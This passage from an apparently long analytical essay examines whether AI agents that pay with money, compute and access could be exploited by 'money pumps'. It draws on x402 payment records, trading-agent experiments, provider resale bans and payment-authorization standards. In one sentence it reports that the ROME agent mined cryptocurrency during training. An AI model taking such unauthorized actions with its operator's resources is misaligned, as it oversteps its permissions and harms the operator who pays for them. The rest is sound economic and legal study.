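The value of independent trade is very uncertain, but it can't exceed $20.3 million, the amount Ling and colleagues couldn't prove fictitious. That amount includes the internal payments because a company that manages wallets for many customers could produce the same pattern. At the low end, only $187,861 demonstrably went from a payer outside the seller's group to a service in Coinbase's public catalog. The rest of the unattributed money went to recipients the researchers couldn't name, some of which may be private services.

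There also appears to be little circular trade in the payments. Each group of wallets mostly pays one central seller, so a map of the payments looks like separate stars. The 20 largest stars contain 93% of the payments. Two wallets rarely pay each other, which they would do if agents regularly sold things back to the sellers they bought from. In the pump through money, compute and access, for example, the agent receives $16 for a pass and pays $17 for hours.

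Ling and colleagues point out that an honest network of shops and customers would also look like a collection of stars, so the pattern doesn't show that the payments are fake. It does suggest that wallets that buy through x402 seldom sell through it. These records wouldn't show a pump in which the agent received its money by another route.

### How much of the money comes from AI agents

An AI agent and a simple script leave identical records when they pay. In *Who's Actually Paying?*, Hodge (2026) of the blockchain analysis company TRM Labs tried to tell them apart. Hodge started with 198.9 million payments, worth $52.7 million in total, made on Base and two other blockchains since May 2025. Removing payments that wallets made to themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sales by anyone with fewer than ten buyers left $25.6 million.

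Hodge then applied two tests to the payers:

- The permissive test counts a payer as a possible agent if it paid through a facilitator, spent less than a dollar per payment on average, and paid varying amounts. These payers accounted for 7.5% of the $25.6 million.
- The strict test also requires the payer to have kept this up for months, and either to appear in a public registry of agents or to have paid more than one seller. These payers accounted for 0.6%.

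In dollars, the total is about $1.9 million under the permissive test and $154,000 under the strict one. Hodge also estimates that agents spend roughly $5,000 to $11,000 a month. The strict total fits that range, averaging about $9,600 a month over 16 months, while the permissive total averages about $120,000.

Both tests may miss many agents. An agent that always buys the same one-cent query looks like a script, and Hodge acknowledges that many agents could work this way. Both tests also exclude agents that spend more than a dollar per payment. Excluding them could greatly affect the dollar total, because Crowdfund Insider's *Chainalysis Shares Insights on Agentic Payments Reaching Key Milestone* reports that payments of at least $1 make up 95% of the value that x402 moves on Base. The strict test also excludes new agents and unregistered ones, and few owners register their agents. Conversely,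 a script that pays for a metered service could pass the permissive test, because its payments would vary.

Other estimates vary even more, partly because they count different things. For one 30-day period, Levine compared a published figure of $24 million with $3 million from blockchain data and $1.6 million after an analyst removed suspected fake trades. ForkLog's *Bloomberg’s AI Agent Transaction Volumes Overestimated by Fifteenfold* gives the period as February 5 to March 7, 2026.

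Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) reports the largest figure, which covers five blockchains in August 2026. About 88% of the $2.6 billion went through a single service that moves funds between blockchains. The service uses the same kind of signed transfer as x402, and *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) explains that the two can't be told apart on the ledger. Two repeating loops made up 83% of the payments that Bitquery attributed to agents, leaving about 2.2 million payments a month.

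### Why x402 purchases are hard to exploit

Hodge found that 99.6% of the value on x402 was in USDC, a digital token worth one US dollar. An agent therefore can't lose money by trading currencies in a circle. To run a money pump, a counterparty would have to buy compute, access or something else back from the agent.

Agents mostly buy things they use up, such as a search result or a few seconds of processing. Levine describes an example of reselling, StableEnrich, which collects data from several providers and sells it to sales teams' agents for pennies per request. But a company designed that service to resell data, which is different from an agent deciding to sell its spare compute.

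Sellers usually post their prices, so agents don't haggle as they did in Project Deal. Sellers can also advertise a dynamic pricing option called "upto", but Ling and colleagues found it in only 259 of about 25,400 catalog listings, and 185 of those came from a single address that had never received a payment.

A server that posts prices could still quote a different one to each wallet. Every wallet's past payments are public, so a seller could look up what an agent had paid elsewhere before naming a price, making the agent's rates easier to learn. But the agent might have been willing to pay more than the ledger shows.

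Purchases are frequent but small. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports 11.64 million x402 payments on Base over 30 days in mid-2026, from 16,892 buyers to 84,314 sellers. The average buyer made 689 payments of about 5.5 cents each and spent $38. In the earlier formula for expected losses, N × q × L, these buyers have a high number of trades (N) and a low loss per exploited trade (L). The share of trades in which someone could run a money pump (q) is probably close to zero, because these buyers rarely sell anything.

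### Payment fees and the safe band

Cards are too expensive for most of these purchases. Jin and colleagues cite a standard US rate of 2.9% plus 30 cents for online card payments, so the fee exceeds any payment below about 31 cents. Chainalysis found that more than 87% of x402 payments on Base were under 10 cents.

x402 itself charges nothing, but someone has to pay the network. In August 2026, Bitquery found that the network fee on Base was about a fifth of a typical agent payment, where the median payment was 0.6 cents. Only one payment processor took a percentage from the payments it handled. It charged 1% or 1.25% and earned $59,295 that month. Coinbase introduced a charge per payment for its facilitator on January 1, 2026, and the number of payments on Base then had its largest sustained fall. Several of the largest groups of wallets were winding down at about the same time, so the charge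 may not be the only cause.

Lower fees allow small money pumps that card fees would prevent. Suppose the product P of an agent's exchange rates is 0.80, as in the earlier example, and compute and access can be transferred without loss. A counterparty pays the agent for a pass, swaps the pass for hours, and sells the hours back to the agent. Two of these trades involve a payment. The table shows the smallest stake at which the counterparty profits.

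| | Fee per payment | Smallest profitable stake |
|---|---|---|
| Card | 2.9% plus 30 cents | $3.72 |
| x402, if the counterparty covers the network fees | About a quarter of a cent | About 2 cents |
| x402, if a facilitator covers them | Nothing | Any amount |

A spending limit of $1 per trade would protect the agent from this pump if it paid by card, but not if it paid through x402. A ban on selling the pass would stop the pump with either payment method.

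### A ceiling on the losses

The records give a rough upper limit on what counterparties could take from agents through x402. The table applies an assumed 20% loss to all spending by agents, which is far more than money pumps alone are likely to take.

| Estimate of agents' spending | Per month | A 20% loss |
|---|---|---|
| Hodge's monthly range | $5,000 to $11,000 | $1,000 to $2,200 |
| Hodge's permissive test, averaged over 16 months | $120,000 | $24,000 |
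| Everything that Ling and colleagues couldn't prove fictitious | $2.2 million | $440,000 |

The first row is the total for all the agents in Hodge's estimate. A developer that bore the whole loss might still find it worth spending $300 to fix an inconsistency, as in the earlier example. But these agents probably run on many different models, and their users would bear the losses. The last row is an extreme case because it counts every payment that might be genuine as one made by an agent.

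These limits could rise quickly if agents start to spend more. According to Hodge, though, the number of agents using x402 peaked in mid-2026 and then fell, while the amount they spent stayed small.

### Purchases outside the public records

Many purchases by agents don't use a blockchain. Visa's *agentic payments from the ground up* distinguishes tiny payments between programs from purchases that an agent makes for a person, such as a flight or a subscription. These purchases are as large as ordinary online ones and mostly go through cards. Visa estimates that x402 had moved $15.0 million by April 21, 2026, excluding suspected fake trades and tests, but gives no total for cards. The cost of a few hundred plane tickets a month could exceed Hodge's entire monthly range.

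Agents can already make purchases by card. Entrepreneur's *Robinhood CEO Predicts That AI Agents Will Catch Up to Human Traders* describes the virtual credit cards with set budgets that the brokerage Robinhood offers for customers' agents. OpenAI and Stripe have a standard for buying things during a conversation with an AI assistant. Hodge gives no volume for that standard, and chose x402 partly because all x402 payments are visible.

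The Machine Payments Protocol, a newer system, settled about $25,000 in roughly 115,000 payments in the first weeks after its launch in March 2026, according to Visa. Public data cover only part of its use because it also accepts payments outside blockchains, which the data company Dune leaves out of its public dataset (*Agentic Payments*).

Prepaid accounts are probably a much larger gap. Companies usually pay for an agent's own computing through an account with a model provider, and these payments appear in no public ledger. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) spent $203.61 on model fees to have Claude Fable 5 make 416 trading decisions. Hodge's range for all the agents' monthly spending equals the cost of 25 to 54 such experiments.

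A prepaid account usually offers no more opportunity for a money pump than x402 does, since the customer buys at listed prices and can't sell its credit back. Company procurement could offer more, because suppliers that negotiate with the same agent every month can learn its limits and tailor their prices. But the agent mostly buys things for the company to use, so overcharging is a more likely problem than a money pump. Procurement contracts are private, so outsiders can't measure either problem.

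### Agents that trade financial assets

Agents that trade stocks or cryptocurrency are much more exposed than agents that buy data, because they can sell what they buy, they trade repeatedly, and other traders can profit from their mistakes.

The number of such agents is growing. In September 2026, Robinhood offered trading agents to all of its roughly 29 million customers (Roberts, 2026, *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*). Customers had already opened more than 150,000 accounts for agents through an earlier, more technical version. Roberts writes that agents transact on the platform nearly 30 million times a day, but *Would You Let an AI Agent Trade Crypto for You?* (finanzen.at, 2026) gives that figure for how often agents use Robinhood's tools. The second reading is more plausible, because 30 million trades a day would be about 200 per account. Neither article gives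 the number of trades.

Jin and colleagues sampled 605 public blockchain wallets belonging to registered agents that offer services to other software. From January to the start of August 2026, 445 of the wallets were active and made 13,079 trades on cryptocurrency exchanges. This is about 29 trades per active wallet, or about four a month. The ledger doesn't show whether an AI model chose any of these trades.

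Barton and colleagues' record is more informative because they ran the agents themselves. For 21 days in February and March 2026, 3,505 agents traded 12 memecoins (tokens whose value depends mostly on their popularity) with their users' cryptocurrency. About every five minutes, each agent decided whether to buy, sell or wait. The agents traded about $20 million, more than 1,800 times the top of Hodge's monthly range for x402.

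This market met several of the conditions for a money pump. The agents could buy and sell several assets, they traded often, and their trades were public. But they traded at prices set by automated market makers, so no counterparty could bargain with them individually. Each trade also cost 2.3% in fees. A trader who bought a token and resold it to the agents would pay the fee twice, and would profit only if the agents paid at least 4.8% more than the trader had paid.

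The median agent finished with about half its starting money, and only 16% of agents made a profit. Repeated buying and reselling could cause such a loss even if no one exploited the agent. At a cost of 2.3% per trade, an agent that bought and resold with all its money would lose half of it in about 15 round trips, even if prices never moved. The agents averaged about 87 actions each, although many involved only part of their money. Together, the users withdrew 92% of the cryptocurrency they had deposited, so some agents must have done much better than the median.

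The agents also behaved alike, which makes them easier to exploit. Of the 3,454 active agents, 1,544 bought the same token within an hour on March 1. All of them used the same model, Qwen3-235B. A trader who could predict such a rush could buy the token first and sell it to the agents at a higher price. The trader's profit would come from single bad trades rather than from a money pump.

A second group of several hundred agents traded cryptocurrency derivatives from June to August 2026, mostly with simulated money at real prices. Over the latest four days that Barton and colleagues compared, 41% of the agents' completed trades made money, against 50% for a sample of human traders on the same exchange. The agents' main mistake was to borrow too much when prices were volatile. Their median position was five times the money behind it, whether markets were calm or volatile. Only 3.2% of positions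 lost so much that the exchange closed them, but these accounted for 74% of gross losses.

The agents' choices were inconsistent, but this didn't seem to reduce their profits. Barton and colleagues showed models the same recorded market situations three times each and made them choose a trade. Claude Fable 5 changed its choice in 35% of the situations, and two Qwen3.7 models did so in 90% to 95%. The different choices performed about equally well, no better than chance. Training that rewarded profit in these situations would therefore have done little to favor a more consistent model.

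Changes outside the model helped more than changes to its reasoning. Adding automatic orders to sell after a 2% loss or a 4% gain would have improved the average result by 0.39% per position. Asking the agents to work out how far the price could move before the exchange closed their position didn't change the size of the positions they took, and the agents that stated the figure lost their positions more often.

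These results may not apply to other markets. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (2026), the same group's earlier paper on the memecoin agents, lists its limits as one trading venue, one family of models and one 21-day event. The model also stayed the same throughout, so trading losses couldn't change it.

That may not be true of later agents. Barton and colleagues have trained a model on 41,203 recorded decisions and plan to use reinforcement learning on continuations of the trading record. If the reward is profit, losses to other traders could shape the next model's behavior, as the money-pump argument requires. But the agents would learn about assets that all have a market price in dollars, not about how much compute to give up for a login.

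## Contracts, laws and trust that block conversion

Unlike agents that trade cryptocurrency, most deployed agents have no right to sell what they buy. Their suppliers' contracts usually forbid resale, and where a sale is lawful, a person or firm has to take responsibility for it. The table covers the six conversions among money, compute and access. The API credits in the first row are prepaid use of a model through its application programming interface (API), which lets other programs use the model.

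| Conversion | Lawful route | Cost or delay | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money to compute | Buy cloud time or API credits | The posted price, usually with no wait | Spending limits |
| Compute to money | Sell a cloud reservation, rent out one's own hardware, or sell work done with the compute | For a reservation, a 12% fee and at least 30 days | Bans on selling credits and on mining |
| Money to access | Subscribe or pay per request | The posted price, usually with no wait | Websites that turn agents away, and internal systems that aren't for sale |
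| Access to money | Almost none for a login itself | | Bans on selling keys and leasing accounts |
| Compute to access | No ordinary market | | Sellers of access want money |
| Access to compute | Use an account's quota or free credits | None, until the credits expire | The agent can use the account but can't trade it away |

The last conversion isn't really an exchange, because an agent that uses a login to reach a compute quota still has the login afterwards. A money pump works only if the agent gives the login up.

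### Buying compute

Money buys compute within minutes. OpenAI's *What is prepaid billing* lists a minimum purchase of $5 and describes an option to buy more credits automatically when the balance runs low. An agent can also use the Machine Payments Protocol (MPP) to pay without holding credits. The payments company Stripe wrote the protocol with the blockchain company Tempo, and Stripe's *MPP* describes the same sequence of request, price and payment as x402.

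An agent can't always convert all its money into compute at once. OpenAI caps the credits that an account can hold at one time, and the cap depends on the account's history of usage and payments. An agent with $10,000 and a new account might have to buy credits in stages.

### Selling compute

Providers' contracts block the most direct way to turn credits back into money. OpenAI's *Service credit terms* (2026) describe credits as "not redeemable, refundable, or exchangeable for any sum of money", except where the law requires it. The company prohibits selling, giving away or trading credits, and may cancel the credits or close the account if it finds evidence of an attempt. Under Anthropic's *Supplemental Credit Terms* (2024), a customer "may not transfer or sell Credits". Both companies' credits normally expire after a year.

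Mining cryptocurrency would get around these bans, because it turns processor time into money without the miner having to find a buyer for that time. The ROME agent mined cryptocurrency during training. Amazon's cloud business, AWS (2026), forbids customers from mining on its services.

AWS's rules also limit turning free credits into money. A new AWS account is eligible for $100 of credits, so without these rules someone might open many accounts, spend the credits on reserved processors and sell the reservations. AWS (2024) doesn't normally accept promotional credits for the upfront fee on a reservation. It voids credits that a customer sells, and credits in an account that a customer opened only to get them.

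A contract can't physically stop an agent from running a stranger's program on its employer's processors and taking payment for it. A ban adds a risk to the trade, rather than the total loss that the simple model of one-way conversion assumes. Suppose a counterparty keeps $100 of credits in its own account, and each forbidden trade has a 2% chance of costing it those credits. The expected cost is $2 per trade, which is more than the $1.15 that the earlier pump, with a $16 stake and a 5% loss per transfer, earned from three trades. A counterparty with an empty, disposable account would have much less to lose.

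### Lawful markets for used compute

AWS runs a market where customers can sell compute that they no longer need. A Reserved Instance is a commitment to one type of AWS machine for a fixed term, in return for lower fees. AWS's *Sell Reserved Instances for Amazon EC2 in the Reserved Instance Marketplace* sets out who can sell one:

- The seller needs a bank with a US address and has to complete a tax interview. Verifying a new bank account can take two weeks.
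- The reservation must have been active in the seller's account for at least 30 days and have at least a month left to run.
- AWS keeps 12% of the sale price, and an account can sell at most $50,000 of reservations in its lifetime.

Only an AWS account's root user, the login with full control over the account, can register as a seller, and an agent wouldn't normally have that login. But once a person has registered, an agent with the right permissions could list reservations for sale through AWS's command-line tool.

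A counterparty would struggle to pump money out of such an agent. Suppose the agent sells a reservation for $1,000 and receives $880 after AWS takes its 12% fee. AWS takes 12% again when the counterparty sells the reservation back, so the counterparty has to charge $1,136 to recover its $1,000. At that price, the counterparty only breaks even, while the agent pays 29% more than it received and loses $256, all of it to AWS. The counterparty also has to wait 30 days before reselling, although it can use the machine in the meantime.

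It would also be hard to single out one agent, because AWS fills each order from the cheapest matching reservation, whoever is selling it. This is close to the competitive market in which Laibson and Yariv proved that money pumps can't work.

A firm that owns its processors can rent them out without a cloud provider's permission. Its agent could find customers and set prices, but the firm would collect the rent.

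More often, businesses turn compute into money by selling what they make with it. OpenAI's 2025 services agreement bars customers from reselling or leasing access to their accounts, but lets them build OpenAI's models into applications they offer to users. An agent could lawfully buy $20 of compute, use it to write a market study, and sell the study for its employer. If it charged $15, it would have converted money into compute and back into money at a loss of $5, without any adversary. The firms that sold below cost in Agent Bazaar lost money in the same way. Tracking costs would prevent such losses, and requires only a dollar price for compute.

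### Why access is hard to sell

A credential usually belongs to one user, and the issuer can cancel it. OpenAI's agreement limits each end-user account to one person and bans buying, selling or transferring API keys, the codes that identify a customer's programs. The company can suspend a customer for breaking the agreement or to stop a security emergency, sometimes without notice. Anthropic's consumer terms allow automated access only through an API key or where the company explicitly permits it, so an agent can't simply take over someone's subscription.

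AWS lets one company assign a whole account to another, subject to its requirements. That could help a firm selling part of its business, but not an agent that wants to sell a day's use of a login.

Even without these rules, a buyer would have reason to hesitate before buying a login. The seller can keep a copy of the password and sell it again, and the provider may lock the account when a stranger logs in. If a login is worth $20 while it works but has a 25% chance of failing before the buyer can use it, the buyer should pay at most $15. In the earlier example, the counterparty bought a pass from the agent for $16 and then traded it for ten hours of compute worth $20. A chance of failure above 20% would make that pump unprofitable, even if all other transfers were free. A law-abiding agent also can't sell its credentials in the markets where criminals sell stolen ones.

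Buying access is easier if the seller lets the agent in. For *Get In, Decide, Prove*, De Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues (2026) visited 555 merchants' websites with two programs that identified themselves as automated. Neither program could read the home page at 105 of the sites, including 8% of sports and venue sites, 29% of retailers and 43% of the 35 travel sites. In a separate assessment of 330 online stores, the researchers could determine the full price, including charges such as tax, at only 18, so an agent with a strict budget often can't tell whether a purchase is within it.

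An agent that works inside a person's own browser may get further, but US law on such agents is unsettled. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues describe how a retailer obtained a preliminary injunction against a shopping agent that operated inside its users' accounts. The agent's developer had chosen not to have it identify itself as an AI agent. A federal appeals court vacated the injunction in August 2026.

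Inside a company, money usually can't buy access. An employee or agent gets a login to the customer database because the job requires it, and the manager who approves the request doesn't charge for it. An agent that often makes such requests could learn which reasons persuade managers, but it wouldn't learn how many dollars or hours a login is worth.

### Who owns what an agent trades

Under existing law, an AI agent can't own assets, make contracts or be liable in its own name, according to Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026), the law firm's notes on a meeting of specialists. The market-study agent's $100 therefore belongs to its employer, and so does the right to use the processors and the database. The agent has permission to use all three, but its employer can withdraw it at any time.

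A person or firm therefore bears the loss from any money pump. They may be able to dispute the charge, and they can lower the agent's limits or switch it off. Each response stops the loss without changing the agent's valuations.

Trade between independent agents is also legally fragile. If neither wallet in a blockchain payment belongs to a person or company, the law doesn't recognize the settlement. The money still moves, but an agent that paid for a login that didn't work would have no contract to enforce.

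The specialists disagreed about how much the law needs to change for AI agents. Several thought that existing rules could adapt, as they had to automated trading in financial markets. Others saw a structural problem, because no legally recognized framework lets someone delegate payment authority to an AI agent. In the UK, choosing a product for a customer is generally unregulated, but initiating the payment is a regulated activity. The agent's operator therefore has to be a regulated firm or work through one.

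Identity checks are another obstacle, because banks have to know who their customers are and an agent is neither a person nor a company. Software can also create millions of wallets in seconds. One proposal is for a person to give an agent a signed digital credential that would connect each of its purchases to that person. If sellers had to carry similar credentials, a seller that had cheated one agent would find it harder to return under a new name, which the sellers in Lei and colleagues' simulated store planned to do.

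Some rules depend on where the parties are. Stripe's *Machine payments* lists payments in stablecoins (digital tokens tied to a currency) as available to businesses in every US state except New York. Export controls and sanctions also limit who can buy computing services. OpenAI's *Business Terms*, which appear to predate the 2025 agreement, forbid using its services to benefit embargoed countries or people with whom trade laws prohibit dealings. An agent that sold spare compute to the owner of an anonymous wallet couldn't know whether it was breaking such a rule.

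### Permission to pay

An operator can cap an agent's spending or require a person to approve each purchase. Several new standards build such limits into the payment itself, so an agent can't exceed them even if someone manipulates the agent.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses signed records called mandates. A user who won't be present for a purchase first signs an open mandate that states their conditions, such as a budget. The agent then finds something to buy and signs a closed mandate for that exact purchase. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires ordinary code, rather than a language model, to then check that the purchase meets the user's conditions.

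The lawyers and payment specialists at the Clifford Chance meeting worried about an agent with a £200 limit that finds the product for £202. AP2's check would reject that payment. The agent can try again only after a rejection, so it can't use one mandate for several purchases. The specification recommends that mandates expire as soon as the task allows, and its current version doesn't cover passing a mandate from one agent to another.

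The Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), OpenAI and Stripe's standard for purchases during a conversation, uses a separate payment token for each purchase. OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec* describes a single-use token with a maximum amount and an expiry date. The example in ACP's *Delegate payment* also includes the merchant and the checkout session.

Money with these restrictions isn't fully interchangeable with other money. A token that is valid for only one purchase at one shop gives the agent no reason to compare that purchase with other uses of the money, and neither does a separate budget for each tool.

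MPP lets an agent that expects to make many small payments open a session. According to Tempo's *MPP Sessions*, the agent first places a deposit in escrow, where neither side can take it freely. As it uses the service, it signs vouchers for the running total. The seller collects the amount on the last voucher, and the rest goes back to the agent's wallet. The agent can't spend more than the deposit.

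These limits reduce how much an agent can lose, but they don't test whether its valuations are consistent. If a user authorizes up to $20 for a database pass, all three systems would let the agent pay $17 for a pass that it would sell for $16. Under AP2 or ACP, however, each purchase in a money pump would need a new permission, which gives the user several chances to notice that the agent keeps buying the same thing.

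### Which circles an ordinary agent can complete

An agent might buy API credits and data at posted prices and use its employer's logins. Trades among money, compute and access can form five circles.

| Circle | Steps the agent can't complete |
|---|---|
| Money → compute → money | Selling compute |
| Money → access → money | Selling access |
| Compute → access → compute | Both |
| Money → compute → access → money | Trading compute for access, and selling access |
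| Money → access → compute → money | Trading access for compute, and selling compute |

The agent can't lawfully complete any of them. The pump in the first example follows the fourth circle, and the agent can lawfully make only one of that circle's three trades, the purchase of nine hours for $17.

Some unusual agents could convert one resource into another and back. An agent that manages cloud reservations for a registered seller could buy and sell compute, with the fees and delays described above. An agent that sells its own work can turn compute into money, but it can't buy the compute back from its customers, because they receive only the work.

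A company could also let its own agents trade money, compute and access with each other, because providers mainly restrict trade with outsiders. AWS permits authorized sharing of promotional credits among accounts in one organization, and OpenAI lets a company's affiliates use its account. The company could give each agent a cash budget and a compute quota. If an administrator also reassigned logins whenever two agents agreed on a trade, the agents could exchange all three resources quickly and with almost no fees.

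One agent could then profit repeatedly from another's inconsistent valuations. The company would lose only the time its agents spent trading, so it might not notice. The losses would push agents toward consistency only if the company judged or trained each one on its own balance.

### Easier payments and inherited prices

The standards that restrict agents' spending also make spending easier. Stripe promotes machine payments as a way to avoid sign-up and checkout steps designed for people. The minimum payment is 50 cents by card and one cent in stablecoins, and sellers can charge fractions of a cent within a session.

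Industry bodies are trying to make such payments more trustworthy. The FIDO Alliance sets standards for secure logins, and its chief technology officer, Kaushik, reports that Google has contributed AP2 to the alliance. Mastercard has contributed Verifiable Intent, a related system for proving what a user authorized. If more merchants can check an agent's authority, fewer may turn the agent away.

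Adoption has been uneven. OpenAI has withdrawn its instant checkout pilot, according to Clifford Chance. Most fraud checks also treat automated behavior as suspicious, so they may block an agent's legitimate purchases.

Easier payment speeds up one-way conversion but doesn't make it reversible, so it could increase waste and overpayment much more than it increases money pumps.

Paying through an MPP session may also lead agents to think of compute in terms of money, because unspent money remains money and the agent pays a stated price for each unit of compute. An agent with prepaid credits can't turn its compute balance back into cash, so it could reasonably treat the two as separate. Tempo suggests, as a possible use rather than a common practice, that an agent could pay several providers of graphics processors by the millisecond and move its work whenever prices change. To do this well,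 the agent would have to compare compute with money constantly.

An agent could acquire a common valuation more directly, from a price list in its operator's instructions. Suppose the list prices an hour of compute at $2 and a database query at one cent. An hour is then worth 200 queries, even though no one swaps hours for queries. An agent that follows the list has consistent rates for money, compute and access without having lost anything in a trade.

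Operators have an ordinary reason to supply such prices. According to the Clifford Chance notes, an agent is worth running only if it produces more value than it costs, and rising token costs make this harder. To check whether an agent is worth running, the operator has to value its compute and its results on one scale, and firms that trade compute already price it in money.

Training text could have a similar effect. It includes price lists, invoices and comparisons of cloud providers, so a language model may associate compute with dollars before it makes its first purchase.

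Inherited prices don't always work as a common valuation. If an agent has 20 hours of nonrefundable compute that expire tonight, it should use them on any job with some value, even one it wouldn't pay the list price of $2 an hour to run. An agent that insisted on the list price would be consistent, but it would waste the hours. OpenAI's billing system follows the same logic when it uses an account's free credits before its paid ones.

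The list may also change when the agent gets a new employer or the employer gets a new supplier. An agent that reads its exchange rates from its instructions can replace them immediately, which suggests it applies its operator's valuation and has none of its own. Repeated training with similar prices might make the rates more permanent, but they would cover only what people buy and sell, so the login to the employer's customer database would still have no price.
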